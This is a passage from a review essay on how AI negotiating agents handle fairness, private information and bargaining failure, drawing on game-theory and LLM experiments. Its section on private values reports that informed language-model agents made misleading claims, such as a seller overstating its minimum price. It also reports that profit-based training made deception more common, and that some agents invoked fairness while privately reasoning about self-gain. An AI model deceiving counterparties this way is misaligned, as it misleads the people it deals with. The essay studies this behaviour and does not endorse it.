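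In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents generally still cooperated in cross-play. In the two bargaining games, performance fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. The table gives the scores for tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining Coin Game. Rows show one player's standard and columns show the other's. "Either" means a flexible agent, described below.

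| | Sum only | Equality only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The clash was almost total in one arrangement (0.12) but harmless when the players swapped standards (0.92), probably because one player gains more from the cooperation coins. If that player cares only about the sum, it treats its partner's attempts to even things up as cheating and punishes them. If it cares about equality instead, it will allow disagreement coins that its partner never tries to take. So in this game, unlike the concert game, two agents with different standards can get along if each asks for less than the other would allow.

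Punishment made matters worse in the Coin Game, but agents can also fail without it, as they did in the concert game. Neither player in that game can profit by choosing a different concert from the other, so the tit-for-tat agents saw no cheating. They had no way to respond and kept choosing different concerts.

The LOLA results are in some ways more worrying, because they show that an agent can have a standard of fairness in practice that no designer chose. In the concert game, different training runs of the same algorithm settled on different concerts, and agents from those runs then failed when they met. In the bargaining Coin Game, however, nearly all the LOLA agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, and those that Stastny and colleagues classed as utilitarian differed too little from the rest to cause much extra failure.

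The tit-for-tat results are weaker evidence about how often standards would differ, because the researchers chose the standards. They also discarded runs of the concert game in which an agent trained to maximise the sum learned the egalitarian outcome instead.

### Agents that can change their standard

Stastny and colleagues propose what they call a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. Their version gives the tit-for-tat agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. It works as follows:

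1. The agent picks one welfare function from its set and plays the cooperative policy for it.
2. If its partner behaves differently, the agent checks whether that behaviour fits some other welfare function.
3. If it does, the agent treats the difference as an honest disagreement and draws again from its own set.
4. If it doesn't, the agent treats the difference as cheating and punishes it.

Suppose a Bach fan that accepts either standard plays the concert game repeatedly with a strictly egalitarian Stravinsky fan, and that one missed concert reveals a disagreement. The Bach fan's starting standard and each new draw are wrong half the time, so the players miss one concert on average. In a game of 20 rounds, they lose about 5% of their total payoff. Once their standards match, neither has a reason to draw again.

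In the concert game, this policy failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. For example, a strict utilitarian and a strict egalitarian never coordinate, however long they play. In the bargaining Coin Game, making one of the two clashing agents flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

Agents whose sets of standards overlap will eventually agree, but it may take a long time. For example, two agents might each have five standards that all require different choices, and share only one. If both draw at random each round, they have a 1 in 25 chance of matching, so on average they fail 24 times before the first success. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent with a long list should give more weight to the standards its partner is likely to hold.

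The larger problem is that a stubborn partner can exploit a flexible one. The next table shows average payoffs in the concert game, ignoring the rounds lost while the players find a match. The Bach fan's payoff comes first.

| | Stravinsky fan is flexible | Stravinsky fan insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach fan is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Bach fan insists on the largest sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

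Each player does better by being flexible when the other is stubborn, and by insisting when the other is flexible. The owners of the two agents therefore face a new bargaining problem over whose agent will be flexible, with the same two good outcomes as before and the same risk of getting nothing.

A cleverer policy can't avoid this trade-off between robustness (cooperating with many kinds of partner) and exploitability. Suppose each standard is an equilibrium when both players follow it, so neither can gain by deviating alone. If the Bach fan follows the utilitarian policy while the Stravinsky fan follows the egalitarian one, the Bach fan can get at most 2. If it could get more, it could also have gained by deviating when both were egalitarian. By the same argument, the Stravinsky fan can get at most 1. Each player therefore gets no more than it would have got by adopting the other's standard.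 According to Stastny and colleagues, a policy that exceeds this limit against a range of standards cannot be part of such an equilibrium, so some partner will be able to exploit it.

### Honest disagreement or greed

All of this assumes that each agent knows the other's rewards, and the tit-for-tat agents need this knowledge both in training and in use. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be unrealistic.

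Private rewards make it harder for an agent to tell whether its partner is honest. Suppose the Bach fan knows its own payoffs but thinks its partner could be either of two kinds of Stravinsky fan. One gets 1 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, as before, and sincerely believes in equality. The other gets 3 from Bach and 4 from Stravinsky. With the second kind, Bach gives the Bach fan 4 and its partner 3, while Stravinsky gives them 2 and 4. The sum, the minimum and the product of the payoffs are all higher under Bach, so a partner of this kind who insists on Stravinsky is being greedy. But both kinds can say "I believe in equality" and choose Stravinsky, so the Bach fan can't tell them apart by their behaviour.

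If the Bach fan always gives in to that claim, the greedy partner makes it every time and gets 4. To deter it, the Bach fan can give in with a probability a that satisfies

4a ≤ 3, so a ≤ 3/4.

The greedy partner then does at least as well by agreeing to Bach. But the honest egalitarian now gets nothing a quarter of the time, as also happened to honest proposers when the responder could not see the size of the pie. The Bach fan prefers this policy when more than a fifth of its partners are greedy. When fewer are greedy, it does better by always giving in, because it would lose more from conflict with honest partners than from exploitation by greedy ones.

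Detecting cheating was difficult even when agents knew their partners' rewards. In early versions of the tit-for-tat agents, random variation in the estimated gains from deviating led the agents to detect cheating where there was none, so the researchers had to change the calculation. An agent that also had to estimate its partner's rewards would presumably make more of these mistakes.

### Choosing the standard that suits

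People tend to believe sincerely in whichever standard of fairness favours them. Separating honest disagreement from greed therefore assumes a distinction that often doesn't exist in people.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a simple case from earlier research. One person works for 7 hours and gets $25, and another works for 10 hours. On average, people who imagined having worked the 10 hours thought they should get $35.24, while people who imagined having worked the 7 hours thought the other person should get $30.29. The 10-hour worker would get $35.71 under equal hourly pay and $25 under equal total pay. Both principles are defensible, and people gave more weight to the one that helped them.

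Their own experiment shows how this bias can stop a settlement. They gave 98 business students the roles of plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each knew the other had read them. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed, the plaintiff received $30,560, the amount a real judge had awarded after reading the same file.

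Before negotiating, the students each predicted the award and earned a reward for accuracy, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Without further instruction, plaintiffs predicted $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 9 of the 26 pairs failed to settle. Other students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. This cut the gap to $4,676, and only 1 of those 23 pairs failed to settle.

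In pairs that failed to settle, the two sides' predictions of the judge's decision differed by an average of $41,800. That gap alone should not have prevented a deal at the start, when settling would have saved them $60,000 in combined fees. But after they had argued for ten minutes, settling could save only $40,000. From then on, if both sides trusted their predictions, no settlement was better for both than waiting for the judge.

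Neither side had private information about the case, so disclosing more facts would not obviously have helped. In an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias did not help either. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

Other evidence links the bias to longer strikes. In the laboratory negotiations in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), a larger difference between the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome strongly predicted a longer strike. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews this research and adds a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where experienced negotiators showed the same bias.

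A recent experiment found a similar gap in business negotiations. Kagan, Hyndman and Qi (2026), in *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining*, randomly assigned 290 people to be entrepreneurs or investors and had them negotiate over shares in a startup. An investment of 200 had a 20% chance of growing to 2,200 and otherwise stayed at 200, so it was worth 600 on average. Afterwards the researchers asked both sides what share a neutral arbitrator would give the entrepreneur. Investors' answers averaged 39.10%, and entrepreneurs' averaged 52.35%.

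Again, more than one answer is reasonable. If the entrepreneur has nothing without a deal, a share of one third gives each side a gain of 200, because the investor has to recover its 200 first. Equal ownership gives the entrepreneur half. The investors' average is between one third and one half, and the entrepreneurs' average is slightly above one half.

This experiment is weaker evidence that different standards cause failure. When a single investor bargained with an entrepreneur who had nothing to fall back on, 17% of negotiations over ordinary shares ended without a deal. But Kagan and colleagues asked about fairness only after the bargaining, so some people may have adjusted their ideas of fairness to justify what they had demanded. The investors' behaviour also suggests that knowing what is fair isn't enough to change what people demand. When the contract guaranteed investors their money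 back, investors and entrepreneurs taken together thought the entrepreneur deserved a larger share, yet investors did not lower their opening demands.

These experiments involved people, and language models may not share the bias. But even an unbiased company could choose a self-serving standard for its agent. The Bach fan's owner can see that the utilitarian rule gives its agent 4 and the egalitarian rule gives it 2, and can defend choosing the utilitarian rule with a good argument.

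### Whether focal points can replace a shared standard

One reply is that agents don't need to agree on a principle if the same outcome seems obvious to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. Two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100. AI agents learn from much of the same text, so perhaps they could find an obvious division in the same way.

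In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 questions that researchers had earlier put to groups of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question listed a few options, and in the main version players earned points only if they chose the same one. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect coordination on a question with five options scores 5.

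When told to coordinate on the Nottingham questions, people scored 2.18, a group of large Llama models scored 2.50, and a group of large Qwen models scored 2.14. On the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.85, and both groups of models scored higher. So models from the same family often coordinate as well as people do.

Mixed groups had more trouble. When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from three developers, people clearly outperformed them on the Nottingham questions. When they combined people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the score was 0.54 lower than people's own on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham questions. People and models favoured different answers to some questions. Most people chose "win money" from a list of prizes, but the models most often chose "win chocolate". When told to pick the most distinctive option, the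 models favoured "win nothing". From a list of years, people tended to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number.

More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose the first item on a randomly ordered list. Asking the models to answer as someone from Nottingham improved coordination, but an agent can use that method only if it knows who its partner is. Aharon and colleagues also note that, in theory, there may be no unique focal point if different outcomes stand out to the two players. Agents can therefore disagree about which outcome is obvious, as well as about which is fair.

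In those questions, the players also had no reason to prefer one match to another. Even a small conflict of interest can make focal points much less useful. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that people coordinated well on an obvious label when the payoffs were equal, but often failed to when the payoffs differed slightly. In the most extreme cases, a payoff difference of about 2% made people coordinate less often than they would have by choosing at random.

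Aharon and colleagues included one game with a real conflict. Two players see discs of different values on a board and, without talking, each assign every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of it. An obvious rule is to give each disc to the nearest player. The table shows average total payoffs over ten boards. Except in the last row, the second player's choices come from recorded games played by university students.

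| First player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Gives each disc to the nearest player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Both players claim every disc | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 |

The model was not told to cooperate but still did better than the students, mostly by avoiding disputes. Even so, a lot of value was wasted. When both players claim everything, each loses a fifth of the value of every disc, so a loss of 20.8 each means that the discs were worth 104. The students captured about half of that, and the model and its student partner captured 58%. The game also rewards stubbornness against a partner that sometimes yields. Switching from the nearest-player rule to claiming everything raised the first player's payoff from 31.7 to 37.5 and drastically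 reduced the second player's, although both players lose if both switch.

In this game, both players could see the value of every disc. Hiding the values might help, because players who don't know whether their interests conflict may be more willing to follow an obvious cue. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea with people. Two players each claimed discs from a board with two on it, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. In one version, each disc was near one player, and the discs were worth, for example, £10 and £11. Each player knew which disc was worth more to them but not which was worth more to the other player.

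A player's own values don't help predict the other's claim, so it is sensible to take the nearer disc. But people found it hard to ignore the extra pound. They coordinated no better than when they knew their interests conflicted, and possibly worse. Even when neither player knew which disc was worth more, they did not coordinate as well as players whose discs had equal values.

Software agents could avoid this mistake, because a designer can make them follow the position of the discs and ignore their own payoffs. If both agents do so, neither can gain by deviating, since claiming the other's disc earns nothing. But the designers would have to choose the same cue in advance. If one cue tends to favour one company and another favours its rival, the companies have to bargain over the cue, unless they find a remedy that needs no shared standard.

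## How payoff-maximising language models bargain with private values

The simplest remedy that needs no shared standard is for each agent to pursue its own payoff, and a fairness rule is useful only if it does better. Researchers build self-interested agents either by prompting a language model to get the best deal for its side or by training it with its own gain as the reward. Neither method guarantees that the agent will maximise its payoff. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), an untrained buyer's agent had a target price of $209 for an item listed at $275. It opened at $209, conceded when it met resistance and eventually paid the full $275, which left it with no gain.

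### Knowing the other side's limit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen had five models trade groceries, each against a copy of itself. Each round was a double auction in which the agents could also send messages, and they earned nothing if they made no deal within six rounds. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was equally likely to be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10, and the buyer's anywhere from $2.10 to $3.00.

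The researchers varied which agents knew the other side's limit and ran 80 trials per model in each of four conditions. An uninformed agent knew its own limit but only the range of the other side's. Each model reached a deal in 97.5% to 100% of trials in every condition. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus, counting failed trials as zero.

| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Each knows only its own |
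|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 31.8% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 35.1% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 33.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 34.5% | 40.4% |

The better-informed agent got the smaller share of the surplus with every language model, whether it was buying or selling. Economic models of similar games predict that the better-informed agent will take most of it.

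The agents' offers explain much of this. Suppose the rice seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, the middle of each range. Applying the five models' average offers to this case gives roughly these prices:

| | Buyer's first bid | Seller's first ask | Buyer's last bid | Seller's last ask | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know both limits | $1.76 | $2.44 | $2.08 | $2.06 | $2.07 |
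| Only the seller knows both | $1.39 | $2.39 | $1.97 | $1.94 | $1.96 |

A buyer that knows the seller's limit rarely bids below it. One that knows only the range opens near the bottom, which was below the seller's limit in about two thirds of trials. It then raises its bid by more than an informed buyer would, but it starts so low that it still gets a better price. The informed seller could hold out, yet it opens slightly lower than usual and concedes more. The researchers suggest that an agent prefers to settle when it knows that a good deal exists. They also cite Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, and compare the buyer's ignorance to a commitment to a low price.

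Some features of the experiment favoured this result. Extra rounds carried no penalty, so an agent could open with an impossible bid and correct it later. The agents were also not purely payoff-maximising, because the prompts described the rice buyer as "willing to pay a bit for convenience" and the seller as wanting "a modest profit". These mild characters may explain why informed agents settled so readily, but they do not explain why the shares changed between conditions, since the characters stayed the same.

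The offers themselves mattered more than persuasion. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer lost about half of its advantage, while the uninformed seller kept most of its own.

The informed agents tried to mislead. GPT-5.2 scored their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full helpfulness even against the agent's own interest), with 1 for claims that are misleading but technically true. When only one agent knew both limits, its average score was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and role. In one trial where each side knew only its own limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its true one. Uninformed agents were somewhat trusting, but the misleading claims did not win informed agents the larger share.

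The exact scores are unreliable. One of the researchers rated 20 trials without seeing the judges' scores, and their ratings matched GPT-5.2's only 27% of the time. The researcher's ratings were lower on average, so GPT-5.2 probably overrated the agents' honesty.

This experiment barely tests whether private information causes bargaining to fail, because a deal was always worth making. The two rice agents could have traded at $2.10 in every trial. The high deal rates show that agents with several free rounds can usually agree on a price when they know that a mutually acceptable one exists.

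### Agreement with the wrong contract

In Liang and Xu's supply-contract game, there is also always a gain from trade, but the agents have to agree on a quantity as well as a payment. The seller makes each unit for 30, and the buyer resells it for 60. Average demand is either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and compared them with an equilibrium calculated for the game. The surplus figures in the table exclude the cost of delay.

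| Models | Agreement | Rounds | Maximum surplus realised | Contracts that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Weakest | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | None |

Failed talks caused only 24% of the lost surplus. Another 63% came from otherwise sensible agreements that set the wrong quantity. The payment in this game doesn't change the total surplus, since it only moves money between the two sides. Loss-making contracts caused another 12%.

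The prompts told every agent to reject contracts that would lose it money. GPT-4o-mini still produced loss-making contracts in 36.2% of its negotiations, and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. These are the two models that do not reason step by step before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the third model in the weakest group, can reason and had a rate of 2.9%. Most of the losses came from buyers that overestimated their revenue. The owner of such an agent would need separate software to check the profit before the agent signs.

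The equilibrium also shows where the extra rounds came from. A seller that moves first should make an offer that suits a high-demand buyer. A low-demand buyer should then make a counteroffer that reveals its demand, and the two should agree in the second round. The LLM sellers instead opened with 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two demand levels, which suited neither type of buyer. Some high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones, as theory predicts, but they did so least when waiting reduced their payoffs the most, although the equilibrium predicts the most posing in that case.

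Part of the delay seems to come from a lack of skill. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, it reached agreement sooner, with no clear change in the undiscounted surplus or how it was divided.

Their experiments also show that judging a model by how it bargains with itself can be misleading. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max played both sides, the buyer took 91% of the surplus. Much of the buyer's success came from facing a weak seller, as Qwen3-Max sellers kept only 27% against the strongest OpenAI and Google models. The results in *Used Car Salesbots?* come from models playing themselves, so they may not hold when different companies' agents meet.

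### When there may be nothing to gain

A tournament by Bergemann and colleagues gives better evidence on bargaining failure, because the agents could not be sure that a worthwhile deal existed. Each of five models from 2025 played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. All 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, only 400 of which offered a gain from trade, for 15,000 negotiations in all. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) appears to describe the same tournament but gives no deal rates.

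The agents had ten rounds and could look up past prices, send messages, make binding offers or walk away. Their prompts told them to maximise their own gain, forbade deals at a loss, and recommended opening with an ambitious offer and then making smaller and smaller concessions. The table covers the items with a gain from trade. "Share" is the average share of the surplus when the agents reached a deal. DeepSeek-V3's deal rates are approximate.

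| Model | Share as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share as seller | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94% | 49.6% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

Overall, the agents closed about 94% of the worthwhile deals. On the items with no gain from trade, sellers accepted a loss in about 1% of negotiations, and buyers did so even less often. Self-interested agents can therefore tell good deals from bad ones fairly well, even when each side's limit is private.

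High opening demands did not seem to cause the failures. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models, and still closed the most deals. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, the fastest rate among the sellers. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave up only 43% and closed the fewest deals as a seller. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, but its negotiations were also the shortest, and it did worst of all, failing to close 13.6% of the worthwhile deals. With only five models, these patterns could have other causes.

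Tough bargaining did cause a different problem, which is that a strong agent can push a weaker one into a deal when there is nothing to gain from trading. GPT-4.1 sellers facing an o3 buyer sold at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations, and Gemini-2.5-Flash sellers did so in 9.5%. When o3 played both sides, no seller sold at a loss.

### Training on profit

Prompted models often earn less than they could, so companies have a reason to train them. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, using reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if it reached no deal, with no bonus for honesty or penalty for dishonesty.

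A trained buyer that knew both limits lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus compared with an untrained one. Trained sellers with the same advantage raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training algorithm. With the more aggressive algorithm, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. Before training, buyers in this condition had kept an average of 63% of the surplus.

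The sellers gained more, but their deal rate fell by 13 percentage points with one algorithm and 28 with the other, in a game where every missed deal is a waste. On the four-point scale, honesty fell by about 0.35 points for buyers and 0.44 to 0.72 points for sellers. The training made deception more common without directly rewarding it.

The researchers also trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour and deals became rarer, although two agents that learn together might have settled on an even split and agreed reliably. With the more aggressive algorithm, when only the buyer knew both limits, the pair realised 83.1% of the surplus, down from 90.0% before training. In other tests of the jointly trained models, this share fell by as much as 14 percentage points. This is probably because asking for more can benefit the seller while making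 the pair worse off, as it can with a single final offer.

Without messages, the most aggressive trained seller's deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5% when only the buyer knew both limits, and the trained buyers lost most of their price advantage. The damage to honesty and the higher prices also appeared with items costing up to $10,000, but all of these results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

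Bergemann and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, then practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in deals. The smaller model's share as a seller against GPT-4.1 rose from 32.5% to 60.6%.

This usually reduced the number of deals closed, sometimes sharply. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97.3% of worthwhile deals before imitation and 49.3% after. Its owner would also have earned less. Before training, the model earned 39.4% of the surplus in the deals it closed, or about 38% counting the deals it missed. Even if it had taken 68% in each deal after training, the highest share that any trained seller reached in any price group, it would have earned only about 34% overall. The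 smaller model improved on both measures as a buyer, closing 69.8% of deals instead of 53.5%, probably because it had negotiated so badly before.

Reinforcement learning then undid the change. The larger model's deal rate as a seller recovered to 99.0%, and its share fell back to 40.2%. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gave an agent its share of the surplus for a profitable deal and no profit reward for either walking away or making a deal at a loss. This encouraged agents to close deals without discouraging bad ones. When there was no gain from trade, the smaller model, as seller, had accepted a loss in 4% of negotiations before training and 0.5% after imitation. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 4% again against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against a model it had not trained with.

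Similar rewards therefore made Qwen3-8B bargain harder in one experiment and more softly in the other, perhaps because the starting points and partners differed. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the agent trained against an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B that gave way to extreme prices. In the other experiment, the model had already learned to hold out, and the easiest way to earn more against GPT-4.1 was to close more deals. Profit-based training seems to teach an agent what works against its training partner, which may not work against others.

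A third experiment supports this concern. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 models to sell contracts with seven to ten terms, using OpenAI models as buyers. One small seller, trained with unusually large updates, improved much more against another OpenAI buyer than against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. It also started more than half of its messages with "I appreciate".

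Other sellers in the experiment improved more broadly. On a scale where the seller's best possible contract scores 1 and no deal scores −0.3, a 12-billion-parameter seller's score rose from 0.525 to 0.601 after training. The trained seller named specific terms in its first message in 77% of negotiations, and a larger trained model did so nearly every time. Untrained sellers did so in at most 26%. Tabacof and Joglekar cannot tell whether these ambitious openings caused the gains. Failing to reach a deal earned a lower reward than even the worst possible contract, so the sellers had no reason to learn when to walk away.

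Training sometimes matters more than size. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained buyer with 30 billion parameters outperformed an untrained model with a trillion. But the smallest Gemma seller scored 0.460 after successful training, which was still below the untrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma seller.

Some trained agents also learn to sound committed. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, the trained buyer opened below its target in 78% of price negotiations, up from 3% before training. The share of its messages containing phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3%. If the agent holds to these statements, it runs the same risk of failing to reach a deal as a seller that can name only one price, but if it doesn't, other agents that train against it can learn to ignore them.

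### Departures from equilibrium

Even agents instructed to be selfish divide the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. In Liang and Xu's experiments, both agents were told how much each of them lost by waiting, and in equilibrium the more patient side gets much more. When the seller was far more patient, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When the buyer was far more patient, it got 71%, compared with about 91% in equilibrium. GPT-5.2 often referred to fair splits in its private reasoning, but some agents appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning privately about their own gain. A model prompted to be "selfish" is therefore a poor approximation of a payoff-maximiser, and an experiment that compares it with a "fair" model may be comparing two degrees of fairness.

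The agents in the Yale tournament also closed more deals than equilibrium play would allow. For an item advertised at $100 on Craigslist, the simulation drew the seller's limit from between $30 and $45 and the buyer's from between $20 and $105. If both agents knew these ranges, the best unsubsidised procedure, calculated by Myerson and Satterthwaite's method, would complete only sales in which the buyer's limit exceeded the seller's by at least about $7, or 89% of the worthwhile sales. The percentage is lower for items whose past prices varied less. The models completed an average of 94% across all items. The comparison is rough because the agents saw only past prices, but it suggests that they conceded more than payoff-maximisers would, and so completed trades that are lost when bargainers fully exploit their private information.

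The deals the models lost were probably worth more than those that must fail in theory. In the Craigslist example, the best procedure loses 11% of the sales but still realises about 99% of the total surplus, because the lost sales offer only small gains. The models also lost deals with larger gains. Gemini-2.5-Flash buyers missed about 10% of worthwhile deals in the fifth of cases where the buyer's value was highest, which usually had the most surplus to share. Better bargaining could prevent many of these failures without changing the agents' goals.

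Agents can also fail because they cannot find a deal that suits both sides. In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), agents with step-by-step reasoning switched off had to find a mutually acceptable contract among 1,440 possibilities, and they agreed in fewer than 7% of negotiations in every main condition. A rule for splitting the gain evenly would not have been enough, because the agents first had to find a contract that produced a gain.

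## Fair and self-interested agents compared in experiments

Researchers have compared fair, generous or friendly agents with selfish or aggressive ones in several games. A fairness rule can affect how often two agents agree, how much their agreements are worth in total, and which side gets most of the gain, but a rule that improves one of these outcomes often does little for the others.

An early comparison used small neural networks that learned by trial and error. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues had two agents divide a pool of items. Neither agent could see how the other valued the items. Selfish agents earned the value of their own items, while prosocial agents earned the total value both received. The agents could exchange concrete proposals, send strings of symbols with no fixed meaning, or both. Selfish agents learned to negotiate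 fairly with proposals but could not use the symbols effectively. Prosocial agents learned to use the symbols to find good divisions.

This fits Fearon's point that rivals have little reason to believe each other's messages when lying carries no penalty. Prosocial agents share one reward, so they have no motive to mislead each other, but this also leaves them with nothing to bargain over. They also follow the utilitarian rule, which can leave one agent with almost everything.

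In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) trained self-interested agents to negotiate. Each new agent learned its best reply to a mixture of earlier agents, and some versions chose that mixture using the Nash bargaining solution, a fairness standard from bargaining theory. People then negotiated with the agents over items with private values. Some agents achieved about the same combined payoff with people as people achieved with each other. This is encouraging, but human pairs are a modest benchmark because they left a lot of money unclaimed in the ten-second bargaining experiment.

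### Fair and aggressive driving agents

The most direct comparison comes from *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), which breaks down its results by each agent's objective. One agent represented all the self-driving vehicles on a road and the other all the human-driven ones, and they had to divide the road space. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. They reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials.

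Both agents knew how dense each kind of traffic was. In every round, each agent set a private target, then publicly claimed a share of the road with a message supporting the claim. If the two claims added up to no more than the whole road, each agent got its share and any unclaimed road stayed empty. Each round after the first cut the value of the result by 10%. If five rounds passed without agreement, the software divided the road in proportion to traffic.

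The researchers prompted aggressive agents to get as much road as possible, even at the other side's expense, and fair agents to seek a division that was fair to both. For each pairing, they tried 45 combinations of traffic densities three times each. They ran every pairing with and without a passage of facts about traffic and safety in the prompts.

| Pairing | Agreement, with traffic facts | Average rounds, with traffic facts | Agreement, without traffic facts |
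|---|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.85% | 3.77 | 29.63% |
| Only the human-driven side fair | 54.81% | 2.82 | 70.37% |
| Only the self-driving side fair | 83.70% | 1.77 | 85.93% |
| Both fair | 99.26% | 1.10 | Nearly all |

Fair agents reached more deals than self-interested agents. Zhou and colleagues count a deal as efficient if it uses more than 80% of the road. With the traffic facts, fair pairs agreed in 134 of 135 trials, but only 98 of these deals were efficient, or 72.59% of all trials. Without the facts, fair pairs reached efficient deals in 56.30% of trials.

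Aggressive pairs reached agreement in 43 of 135 trials. These 43 agreements used 96% of the road on average, and 42 of them were efficient, so aggressive pairs reached an efficient deal in 31.1% of all trials. Fair pairs produced more than twice as many efficient deals, although a deal between fair pairs was more likely to waste road than one between aggressive pairs.

The 43 agreements between aggressive agents also came almost entirely from the easier cases, in which the two kinds of traffic differed in density. Aggressive pairs agreed in 42 of those 120 trials, but in only 1 of the 15 trials with equal densities. The low rate at equal densities is surprising because an even split is the obvious answer there. The average durations imply that the aggressive pairs that agreed took an average of 1.1 rounds, so pairs that did not settle in the first round usually failed to agree.

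In one deadlock between two agents, the self-driving side lowered its claim from 85% of the road to 65% over five rounds, while the human-driven side raised its claim from 30% to 50%. The claims added up to 115% throughout, so the agents got no closer to agreement.

A single fair agent helped much more on the self-driving side than on the human-driven side. This was partly because the traffic facts included human drivers' need for more space to be safe. The fair agent for human drivers used this to justify a larger share, much as the mock plaintiffs and defendants sincerely favoured their own side. Removing the facts narrowed the gap between the two pairings from 28.89 percentage points to 15.56. Differences in the prompts may explain some of the rest. The aggressive agent facing a fair human-driven side was told to take as much as possible even if this "harms" the other side, while the aggressive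 agent in the reverse pairing was told only that the other side's share might shrink.

The study compares agreement, duration and road use across these pairings, but not the shares that a fair agent and its aggressive partner received, so the owner of a fair agent can't determine from it whether the extra deals were worth the terms.

### What self-interested drivers would have done

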